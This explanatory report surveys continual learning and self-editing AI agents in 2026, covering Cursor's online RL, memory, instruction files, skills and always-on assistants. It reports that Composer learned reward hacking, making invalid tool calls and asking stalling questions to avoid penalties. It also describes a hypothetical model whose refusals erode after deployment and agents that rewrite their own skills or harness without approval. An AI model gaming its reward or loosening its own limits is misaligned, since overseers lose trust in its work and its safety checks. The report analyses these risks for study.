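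Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they train on it. In a simplified version of their scheme, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

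The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. It is +0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. A model trained to maximise the reward therefore learns to withhold suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted, so Cursor doesn't need a second model to filter them. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

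Cursor's training method only works with data from the version being trained, so after each update the company has to release the new version to users and see how they respond. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but bad ones interrupted them less often.

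In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its model for agents that carry out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could ship a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

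Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, it found that:

- the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often,
- users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and
- responses came 10.3% faster.

These gains are modest for such a complex system, but they come from people doing real work, which makes them more convincing than the same gains on a benchmark.

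Training on live behaviour also taught Composer unintended ways to avoid penalties. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer therefore faced no penalty for invalid calls on difficult tasks, and it learned to make them when it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

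Cursor's rapid retraining is not quite continual learning by the strict definition. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves users, everyone gets the same version, and Cursor tests each one before release. Still, a programmer who starts work in the morning may have a different model by mid-afternoon, changed partly by what other programmers did overnight.

Cursor may not have kept up this pace. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, does not mention the five-hour cycle and credits the model's improvement to harder artificial tasks and more precise feedback during training. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) describes a more conventional training loop at Cursor, in which ratings, comments and user tests shape the next round of training.

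Cursor's data is now used beyond its own products. SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Grok 4.5, the first joint model, trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to So (2026) in *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*. The model learned from use, but in one large batch before its release.

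### Have the leading developers gone further?

Elon Musk came closest to promising a model that keeps learning after release. He announced in February that Grok 4.2 would improve every week based on real-world use, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. Even if it did, weekly updates would be frequent retraining rather than continuous learning by the deployed model.

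Writer, which sells AI to businesses, may have gone further with what it calls self-evolving models. Radical Ventures says these models periodically add short-term insights to their weights. Radical Ventures is an investor in Writer, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to sell any general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. A laboratory may have achieved this internally without releasing it.

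The leading developers also may not need continual learning. Lambert expects larger models with more context to become indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

### Recent research methods

Google has tried changing the design of the model. In Titans, a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen, according to the publication Transformer. In a later design, Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a test model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". HOPE is also small,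 with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

*In-Cell Learning* describes a way to add knowledge to a released model while keeping the original version recoverable. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. Suppose three neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any number between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so a weight can move from 0.2 to 0.23 and still round back to its released value. Liu and colleagues store new knowledge in these small changes. The update is a separate file, and anyone can subtract it to recover the original model exactly.

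On published models, the method stored 83 to 99% of a set of real facts. The team then taught an 8-billion-parameter model six tasks in sequence, and ran the whole experiment twice. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, partly because the researchers replayed old material alongside the new. In a smaller experiment, replay raised retention of the first task from 19.3% to 84.8%.

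The model got worse at learning, however. Its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the sixth. It also lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, over the full sequence. Developers who used this method in a product would have to start again from a new base model every so often, which is roughly what they do now.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from other recent research that learning through weight updates may be closer than most people assume. These results make that plausible for small batches of facts, but they don't yet show a model picking up new skills over months of messy everyday use.

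### Would tests before release still mean anything?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning would undermine how governments and companies check AI systems. At present, a developer trains a model, freezes it, has it tested and releases it. The test results apply to the released model because it is the same one that was tested. If the weights change with use, people are soon using a different model from the one that was tested.

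Its example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacks. Other users object when it refuses their requests, and most turn out to have good reasons, so it learns that it should usually comply when users object. After six months, it knows more about attacks and refuses less often, though nobody attacked it or decided to change it. Its safety training offers no special protection against this change because it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

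One reply is that a developer can release updates in stages and test each one, as Cursor already does several times a day. On this view, continual learning only requires faster testing, and the five-hour cycle shows that this is possible.

Frequent testing works better for some risks than for others. Automatic tests can show within about an hour whether a model has become worse at programming. But a serious test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon needs experts to question it at length, which they can't do four times a day.

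Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update lowers CodeBot's refusal rate for dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points, too small a drop for any test to flag. With four updates a day, the rate would fall by 12 points in 30 days. Comparing each version with the previous one would miss this, so the developer has to compare each version with the one evaluators originally approved. Composer, for example, gradually began to ask questions more often instead of editing, and Cursor caught the change by monitoring the model's behaviour over time.

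The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. The limit would have to apply to the model's behaviour rather than its weights, because Liu and colleagues found that a badly trained update could keep every weight within its permitted range and still ruin the model. The update raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from about 11 to about two million.

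Staged testing works well for frequently retrained models if evaluators compare each new version with the approved one and run the slow, expert tests often enough. It doesn't work for a model whose weights change while it is in use, because there is no point between the change and its use at which to test it. Saved notes cause a milder version of this problem because an assistant with a year of memories may not behave like the one evaluators tested without any, though people can delete the notes.

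### The stage it has reached

Continual learning in the strict sense has apparently not reached even the first stage, *offered*, in general-purpose assistants from the leading developers, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is available in some industrial software and possibly in Writer's models, and it has been normal for years in recommendation and advertising.

Retraining on usage data is much further along. Cursor made the Tab model it trained this way the default, so programmers benefit without opting in. Other developers do the same more slowly. GitHub, for example, reports several major updates to its edit-prediction model since launch.

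Gradient Flow guesses that weight updates will first become routine in valuable, high-volume work where feedback is clear. Programming fits well because code usually either passes its tests or fails them. Routine updates would probably come later for a bookkeeping assistant, because a wrong payment may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

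## Can deployed agents rewrite their own instructions and code?

An agent with frozen weights can still behave differently next week if it has edited the text and code around the model. Such self-editing ranges from a one-line note to a new version of its own harness. From the shallowest to the deepest, an agent can work on:

- notes that it writes to itself,
- instruction files that the harness loads at the start of each session,
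- skills, the stored directions for one kind of task,
- its own tools or harness, and
- the code or training of the model that will succeed it.

### From a mistake to a rule

Suppose the invoice assistant is allowed to edit its instruction file. On Monday, a supplier sends a credit note for £180, meaning the supplier owes the firm that amount. The assistant mistakes it for an invoice and drafts a £180 payment. The bookkeeper catches the draft and explains that the firm should deduct a credit note from the supplier's next bill.

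1. The model outputs a tool call that adds a line to the instruction file: "Before drafting a payment, check whether the document is a credit note. If it is, deduct it from that supplier's next invoice."
2. The harness saves the line. The session ends, and the weights are the same as they were that morning.
3. On Tuesday, the harness starts a new session and loads the file into the context window.
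4. A different supplier sends a credit note. The rule is now part of the prompt, and the model drafts no payment.

The assistant can save a bad rule in the same way. On Wednesday, it nearly pays a bill twice because a supplier has sent it again, marked "copy", so it writes a rule to skip any document marked "copy". A month later, a supplier's original invoice gets lost in the post and the supplier emails a copy. The assistant skips it, and skips the next one too, because the harness loads the rule every morning. A skipped invoice leaves no draft for the bookkeeper to check, so the firm finds out when the supplier stops delivering, and by then the rule is one of sixty lines and nobody remembers why it was added.

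### Notes the agent writes to itself

Claude Code keeps notes of this kind in its auto memory. One of the four types of note, "feedback", holds the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. If the user asks Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the line to auto memory, where it works as an instruction even though it is stored as a memory.

Auto memory is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. The user sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories" and can open, edit or delete the files. At the start of a session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. If the index grows past that limit, the harness sends the model an error with an instruction to shorten it. A note near the bottom of a long index may therefore not be loaded, even though it is still in the file.

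### Instruction files

An instruction file sits in a project's folder and tells agents working there how to behave. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, while AGENTS.md is an open format that several companies' agents read. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as written by people and recommends adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake twice. The agent can also write the file. One command generates a first version from the project's code, and a user can tell the agent to "add this to CLAUDE.md". Another command looks for outdated or conflicting rules and proposes edits, which take effect only if the user agrees.

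OpenClaw gives its agent more freedom. Its *SOUL.md template*, the default file that describes the agent's character, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The file also contains a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but the agent could edit that request too. OpenClaw recommends keeping the agent's workspace under version control, which would let the user restore an earlier copy.

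These files have spread quickly. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) found CLAUDE.md files in 806 public code repositories in mid-June 2025, and *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) found 4,724 by the end of August. In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked all 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) in thirteen programming languages. It found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The earlier searches also covered unpopular projects, so the real growth was probably much larger than these counts suggest.

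Agents wrote some of this text. Many coding agents leave a marker on the changes they submit. Of the projects with instruction files, 17.7% created them in a marked change, and 36.4% later edited them in one. The projects with later marked edits make up roughly one in ten of all the popular repositories (0.364 × 0.263 ≈ 0.096). The true share could be higher, since some tools leave no marker and some projects forbid markers. But a marker doesn't show which words the agent wrote, or whether a person asked for them.

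Other software also writes to the files. In 44 projects, Zarzycki found that Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, had inserted a warning to the model that the toolkit may have changed since the model was trained.

Researchers disagree about whether instruction files help. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) summarises an ETH Zurich experiment in which the files tended to lower agents' success and raised the cost by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on fewer than twenty tasks each and found that the files could change what the agents did but never turned a near miss into a success. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites a more favourable study, in which agents worked faster and wrote less when a project had an instruction file.

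These experiments mostly test general guidance about a project, which a capable agent can often work out by reading the code. The credit-note rule instead records something the agent had already got wrong. Khatri leaves open whether a fact the agent couldn't have inferred would help more.

### Why old rules stay

Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, an increase of 226%. People sometimes cleared out a file, and 67.2% of deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of the file at once. The file then grew again, faster than before.

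The chance that someone deletes a particular rule halves about every three changes to the file. If it starts at 6%, it falls to about 3% after three changes and 1.5% after six. These chances shrink so fast that they add up to only about 30%, however long people keep editing the file. Most rules therefore survive until the next mass rewrite, and Chakrabarti estimates that people would never individually delete 74.5% of all rules.

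Chakrabarti favours the explanation that people forget why a rule is there. Without the reason, they can only find out whether a rule still matters by removing it and seeing what breaks. This test can mislead, because if two rules prevent the same mistake, removing either one looks harmless, but removing both brings the mistake back. A complete check would have to try every combination of rules, which is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, for the median file of 39 instructions.

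Another possibility is that people remove the bad rules early and the old ones are worth keeping. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea, but it fitted the data worse than assuming a constant chance of deletion.

Recording the reason for each instruction seems to prevent much of the excess growth in an agent's instructions. In an artificial test, a model maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds without knowing the exact requirements. Without comments, the instructions ended up 211.3% longer than the reference set. When the model could use comments to record why it had added each instruction, they ended up only 1.4% longer. Both versions met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the instructions short but didn't make the agent more successful.

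Claude Code already supports such comments, because a maintainer can put a note in CLAUDE.md that the harness removes before it loads the file, so it takes up no room in the context window. Few people record such reasons, though. Chakrabarti found them for only 0.9% of instructions, and Zarzycki, using a looser definition, found that 74.0% of rules came with no reason. If the invoice assistant's file had included the note "added after a supplier sent the same bill twice", the bookkeeper would have known that the "copy" rule was about duplicates.

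### Skills the agent writes

In 2026, OpenClaw changed its position several times on who should approve an agent's skills. In May, the documentation for its *Skill workshop plugin* called the feature experimental. It was off by default, and OpenClaw recommended that a person approve each skill before the agent used it.

In June, OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop* made a good case for that approval. It argued that a user can ignore a bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its future work. Every new skill therefore began as a proposal, which the user could accept, revise or reject.

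By release 2026.10.4, that safeguard was no longer the default, according to *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide. The agent edited its skills without asking, and these direct edits left no saved copy to restore. A mid-October test release removed proposals entirely but saved a copy of the existing skill before every change.

By November, OpenClaw's official documentation, *Skill Workshop*, described a mix of the two approaches. The feature is on by default, and changes apply immediately. Users can undo them or choose a mode that holds lessons from background reviews as drafts.

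The agent can save or correct a skill while it works. After every ten calls to the model in a conversation, a background process also reviews what happened and saves anything worth keeping. A security check rejects some skills, such as those that contain a password. OpenClaw's web interface shows what the agent has learned, but chat-app notifications about this are off by default, so someone who uses the agent only through WhatsApp may not notice.

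OpenClaw also tries to stop skills from piling up. It archives any skill that hasn't been used for 30 days. It also shortens one overlong skill a day, then calls the model a second time to check that no rule was lost. This can still leave mistakes in place. For example, the assistant would use a skill containing the "copy" rule every morning, so OpenClaw would never archive it.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, works in much the same way. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent creates, edits and deletes its own skills freely by default. Users can turn on a setting that requires approval for every change. Hermes can also edit skills in folders shared with other AI tools, unless the user has made those folders read-only.

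Gradient Flow describes such systems as "keeping a person at the approval step", but OpenClaw and Hermes have made that approval optional.

### Changes to tools and the harness

A skill can include scripts, so an agent that writes skills may be writing small tools for itself. Some agents also change the software they run on. The Bau Lab, a research group that runs several OpenClaw agents, reports in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that its agents install tools they need and fix bugs they find.

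The blog post *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware* (lispmeister, March 2026) describes how an agent could work on OpenClaw's own code. The agent finds a problem and writes a patch, a person reviews and merges it, and the agent then rebuilds and restarts the program. This is possible because OpenClaw is open source and runs on the user's machine. An agent in a hosted service has this kind of access to its harness only if the company running the service grants it.

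Access to the harness matters because the harness enforces the firm limits on an agent. Anthropic warns that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells users to use the harness's settings, which apply whatever the model outputs, to block anything that must never happen. An agent that can edit only its instructions can change what it attempts but not what the harness allows, while one that can also edit the harness may be able to change those limits too.

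### Do these edits make an agent better?

Researchers usually test self-editing on tasks with clear scores. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method in which a model reviews attempts at a task, describes in words what went wrong, and derives general rules for a better prompt. On six tasks, the method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%. It also needed as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

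The invoice assistant uses the same kind of reasoning to write its rule, but it keeps its first idea instead of comparing many candidate prompts and keeping the ones that score well, as a developer using GEPA does.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examines how much an edit depends on the failure that prompted it. In one experiment, small models revised their own instructions after seeing either the failure they were supposed to fix or a different one of the same type. Seeing the right failure raised the chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points for one model and 7 points for another, though the 7-point increase could have been due to chance.

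Fixing the failure did not reliably improve results on new questions. When the original instructions were sound, the edits tended to lower the overall score, mostly because the model rewrote a line about the length and format of its answers. The edits helped when the instructions contained a deliberately planted faulty rule that caused many failures.

The best-known system that edits its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM. Its name refers to an older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The DGM uses tests instead of proofs:

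1. It picks a coding agent from an archive of earlier versions, the parent.
2. It usually picks, at random, a task that the parent failed.
3. A separate reasoning model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement.
4. The parent agent makes the change in its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it works well enough, it joins the archive.

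The model inside the agent stays frozen throughout, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, and only the code around the model changes.

The choice of parent balances good scores against variety. An agent with score *s* and *c* children has a chance of selection proportional to

σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1, so the weaker one has a reasonable chance of a turn.

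*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, from 20% to 50%. SICA, another system of the same kind, went from 17% to 53% on a different selection of those bugs.

To check whether the agent learned from its mistakes, a test on the DGM's published logs compared how often a child solved the task its parent had been shown with how often it solved the parent's other failures. Suppose a parent fails 21 tasks and its child solves the shown task plus 2 of the other 20. The difference is 100% − 10% = 90 points, which would be strong evidence that the edit addressed the shown failure.

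The logs showed no such advantage. Across 145 edits, the child solved the displayed task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. A 10-point advantage would almost certainly have shown up. A typical edit in the main run fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6.

The improvement could have come from selection instead. He simulated the main run using edits that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt but made no difference on average, and kept the DGM's own rules for choosing among them. The best simulated agent solved a median of 51% of tasks, almost exactly what the real system achieved. In a real run that dropped the archive and always built on the latest working version, the best score after 80 rounds was only 23.3%. The simulation doesn't rule out other explanations, but it shows that choosing well among more or less random edits would have been enough.

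This is a problem for deployed agents, which rarely have dozens of graded tasks for comparing versions of themselves. For the invoice assistant, the closest thing to a test is the bookkeeper's complaints. OpenClaw checks a new skill for security and format, but not for whether it improves the agent's work.

Later systems try to make better edits. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares evidence from several tasks and lines of descent before each change, whereas the DGM used a single failure. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Scores have also risen, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists one recent system at 78.3% on a 60-task version of the benchmark. But that system used a newer model than the DGM, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from self-editing.

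### When Claude works on the next Claude

At Anthropic, Claude does much of the work of building its successors. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing for the share of the company's code contributions that Claude wrote that month. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

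Claude does not alter itself when it writes training code. The code goes into Anthropic's systems, where engineers increasingly direct and review such work instead of writing it line by line. Months later, it may contribute to a new model, which Anthropic tests before deciding whether to release it. A customer's Claude agent doesn't change in the meantime and has no access to Anthropic's training code. Much of the 90% may also be unrelated to models, since a company's code includes its website and billing system.

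Products such as Claude Code come close to letting an agent rewrite its own code. If Claude writes an improvement to Claude Code and Anthropic releases it, the same model may run inside the changed harness a few days later. But Anthropic decides whether to release the change, whereas OpenClaw's agent can save a new skill while its owner is asleep.

### The stage each kind has reached

| What the agent edits | Who can approve or undo it | Stage in December 2026 |
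|---|---|---|
| Notes to itself | The agent saves them on its own. The user can edit or delete them. | On by default in Claude Code on the user's computer |
| Instruction files | In Claude Code, normally a person asks for the change. Version history can restore the old file. | Offered. Agents have edited the files in roughly one in ten popular open-source projects. |
| Skills | OpenClaw and Hermes require no approval by default. OpenClaw users can undo changes. | On by default in OpenClaw and Hermes |
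| Tools and harness | Whoever runs the agent and controls its code | Offered, mainly to people who run open-source agents themselves |
| A successor's code or training | The developer's engineers | Not a product feature, but routine inside Anthropic |

Instruction files come closest to *widely used*, at least in popular software projects, but people probably still write many of the rules themselves. There are no good figures on how many users leave the default on for notes and skills, or on how often a saved lesson changes the agent's work.

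None of these is yet hard for a customer to do without. If the firm takes away the assistant's permission to edit its instructions, the bookkeeper can still type the credit-note rule into the file in about a minute. Anthropic would find it much harder to stop using Claude to write code. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and they could hardly write that much by hand.

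## How do agents keep working for hours or days, and which products offer it?

An agent's notes, rules and skills have no effect until something starts it. If the invoice assistant runs only when the bookkeeper types a request, an email that arrives on Friday night waits until Monday. Companies sell several kinds of agent that need less prompting, and the words "long-running", "background" and "always-on" cover at least three arrangements:

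- One long task. The bookkeeper asks the agent to find every bill the firm has paid twice in three years, and it works for six hours without a break.
- A scheduled task. The agent starts at two every morning, checks the new invoices and stops.
- An always-on agent. It sleeps until something happens, such as an email from a supplier, and carries what it knows from one piece of work into the next.

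Scheduled tasks are the easiest to build, because a run may last four minutes and need no information from the previous one. A six-hour task has to continue after its context window fills up and perhaps after a crash. An always-on agent seldom works for long at a time, but it may have to keep track of a single dispute for weeks. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) uses "long-horizon" for this need to keep track of something over a long period, and distinguishes it from how long an agent can work without interruption, a common benchmark figure for new models.

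### Always-on agents are mostly asleep

Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) explains that "always on" describes only the user's experience. The agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while it sleeps. When an event wakes it, it does the work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work, which Anthropic calls a run, uses the same loop of model calls and tool calls as any other agent's turn, but an email or a clock can start it as well as a person.

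*Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes building a small platform of this kind. It uses a Microsoft cloud service that suspends each assistant's small virtual computer, stores a snapshot of its disk, and restores it when the next message arrives. Each assistant runs for a few minutes a day. Keeping a computer running for each assistant would mean paying around the clock for a machine that is idle 99% of the time. Starting a fresh computer for each request is cheap, but the assistant would lose its installed tools and half-finished spreadsheets.

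Anthropic divides the software around an always-on agent into five parts.

**The event inbox** is a stored list of things that have happened. Every source, including the mailbox and the clock, adds its events to the list, and a separate program takes events from the list and starts the agent. If the sources called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also records the status of each event and can discard duplicates.

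**Timers** wake the agent when no other event would. They can repeat on a schedule or go off once, for example to remind the agent to check something again on Thursday.

**Memory** stores information from one run for the next. It can use any of the persistent-memory designs in ChatGPT, Claude and the coding agents.

Permissions matter more when nobody is watching the agent. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, use read-only tools to look through a user's connected apps in the background, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026).

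**The outbox** carries the results to the user. An agent that wakes forty times a day could send forty messages, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth an interruption. *Claude Duet*, Anthropic's product page for its always-on assistant, advertises a briefing every morning and then no further messages until something needs the user's attention.

### Waiting three days for a supplier

The invoice assistant uses all five parts to handle its dispute over four extra boxes. At 2 a.m. on Monday, it finds that the bill is for 44 boxes instead of 40. Its permissions allow it to write to suppliers but not to pay them, so it emails the supplier to ask for a corrected invoice. It then saves a note about the dispute, sets a timer for 2 a.m. on Thursday, and stops running.

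If the supplier answers on Wednesday, the email goes into the event inbox and starts a run. The harness loads the note, which gives the model the context to interpret "sorry, we'll take those off". The assistant drafts a payment for 40 boxes, cancels the timer and puts a message for the bookkeeper in the outbox. If no answer comes, the timer starts a run on Thursday and the assistant sends a reminder. The two runs might take six minutes in total, so the assistant is active for about 0.1% of the three-day wait.

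An agent that has to wait three days is better off hibernating than running the whole time. The *Long-running agents* documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts agents, lists what survives when an agent hibernates or restarts. Saved data and saved schedules survive, but open connections to other services and timers that exist only in the running program do not. A reminder for Thursday that relied on such a timer would be lost at the first restart.

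A crash in the middle of a run is harder to deal with. Suppose the computer fails after the assistant has emailed the supplier but before it has set the timer. If the run restarts from the beginning, the supplier gets a second email, and if it doesn't restart, nobody follows up.

Durable execution is a way of programming that avoids both outcomes. Prakash explains that the system running the agent keeps a record of the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the start, but it skips any step with a recorded result and uses that result instead. For the four boxes, it would work like this:

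1. The assistant looks up the order, and the system records the answer, 40 boxes.
2. The assistant emails the supplier, and the system records that the email has gone.
3. The computer crashes.
4. The program restarts. It takes the 40 boxes and the sent email from the record, without repeating either step.
5. It sets the timer, which is the first step with no recorded result.

The record also needs to include the model's replies, because the same prompt can produce a different reply the second time. The new reply might word the email differently or leave out the complaint about the four boxes, and the record would then no longer match what the program was doing.

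The program can still send the email twice if it crashes after sending it but before the system records that it was sent. Repeating a payment is more serious than repeating an email, because it could cost the firm thousands of pounds. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can recognise the second request and refuse it.

Durable execution also doesn't check whether the plan still makes sense. Prakash describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods. In that time the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer at all. At our firm, the bookkeeper might phone the supplier on Tuesday and settle the dispute by agreeing to keep the extra boxes. Unless the assistant checks the ledger again before it acts, it will still send a stern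 reminder on Thursday.

Changes to the agent's software cause a similar problem. If on Wednesday the firm installs a new version that checks the delivery note before the order, the recorded steps no longer match the program that has to reuse them. An agent that edits its own harness could cause the same mismatch.

### When a task outgrows the context window

The difficulty in the six-hour search for double payments is instead the amount of text. If there are 3,000 invoices of 1,500 tokens each, they total 4.5 million tokens, more than four times the largest Claude context window.

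Compaction lets the agent keep working after its context window fills, but the shortened conversation may omit a detail the agent needs later, such as an invoice number. Anthropic points out that the agent can recover the removed messages only if the harness has stored them. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for companies that build their own agents, the agent can retrieve part of the session log, such as the few events before a payment, without loading the rest.

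The agent can also save its progress to a file, in a note such as "Invoices 1 to 412 checked, three possible duplicates, continue at 413." After a crash or a compaction, it reads the file and resumes at invoice 413. This method uses few resources and a person can follow it, but the entries must be accurate. If the agent marks invoice 413 as checked before finishing it, it will skip that invoice after a restart.

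Splitting the work among sub-agents, each with its own context window, avoids much of the compaction. Ten sub-agents could take 300 invoices each, or 450,000 tokens, and each could return a list of about 1,000 tokens. The main agent would then read only about 10,000 tokens. The division has to suit the job, though. If each sub-agent gets a few months' invoices, a bill from March and its duplicate from September may go to different sub-agents, and neither will see both. Dividing the invoices by supplier puts both bills in front of the same sub-agent.

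An agent on a long task also needs a way to tell when the task is finished. Customers of Claude Managed Agents can set success criteria, and Claude checks its work against them and tries again until the work meets them. The Tech Outlook's *Claude introduces Managed Agents; Available in public beta on the Claude platform* reports that this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

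### Long and scheduled tasks on offer

Anthropic opened Managed Agents as a public beta on April 8, 2026, with sessions that can run unattended for hours. Sub-agents, then a research preview, joined the public beta in May. Scheduling followed on June 9, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). Anthropic explains that each scheduled run starts a new session, so a nightly job begins with an empty context window unless the developer has given the agent memory. The developer can pause the schedule at any time.

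Anthropic's products for individual users can run tasks on a schedule too. Scheduled tasks in Cowork run hourly, daily or weekly with access to the user's connected tools, according to HatchWorks, a consultancy. Routines in Claude Code are similar, but can also start when another program sends a signal or when something happens on GitHub, such as a programmer submitting a change for review.

OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks in ChatGPT in January 2025 as a beta for paying subscribers, who could ask for a news summary every morning, for example. For longer jobs, OpenAI offers Codex, which it relaunched in July 2026 and advertises as able to work for "hours if needed" (Torres, 2026, *OpenAI's Rebranded Codex Promises to Work for Hours on Its Own*, citing Ars Technica). GitHub announced a background agent in May 2025. A programmer assigns it a bug report or a request, and it works in the cloud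 and submits its changes for a person to review.

In August 2026, Wired found signs of a more ambitious feature, a "persistent mode", in Codex's public code. *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros* (Miranda, 2026) describes it as a setting in the menu where users choose how much computing effort the model puts in. When on, it would keep the agent working until the user put it to sleep. After finishing a request, the agent would look for useful follow-up work, such as checking that an earlier change had taken effect. Its instructions warned against inventing unrelated tasks or treating what it knew about the user as new permission, and any change outside the user's own system would still need approval.

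OpenAI confirmed that it was testing the mode but had no plans to launch it soon. The company does not appear to have released the mode by early December. Programmers can build something similar from open-source parts. *NanoClaw and Codex CLI* (2026) describes NanoClaw, a software layer that turns Claude Code into an agent that runs research at three in the morning and answers messages on Telegram or Slack.

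### Always-on assistants

Three large companies launched always-on personal assistants within about six weeks of one another in autumn 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports that Meta launched Muse on September 8 and Anthropic launched Claude Duet on October 21. OpenAI announced dots on September 29.

Muse is free in the countries where Meta offers it, though none were in Europe at the start of December. It can watch eBay listings or point out emails the user may have missed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said over 10 million people had used it, according to a Fortune headline of October 22. That figure includes people who tried Muse once as well as those who leave it running.

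Personal ChatGPT subscribers needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use dots until OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan on December 2. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a flat hunter who sets a budget and a list of requirements. The dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep checking listings while the app is closed. The user can see what it is doing, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, and has to approve every purchase. This is close to level L4 on the autonomy scale, where the user acts as approver.

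Duet is much harder to get. It remains a research preview with a waiting list, for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States.

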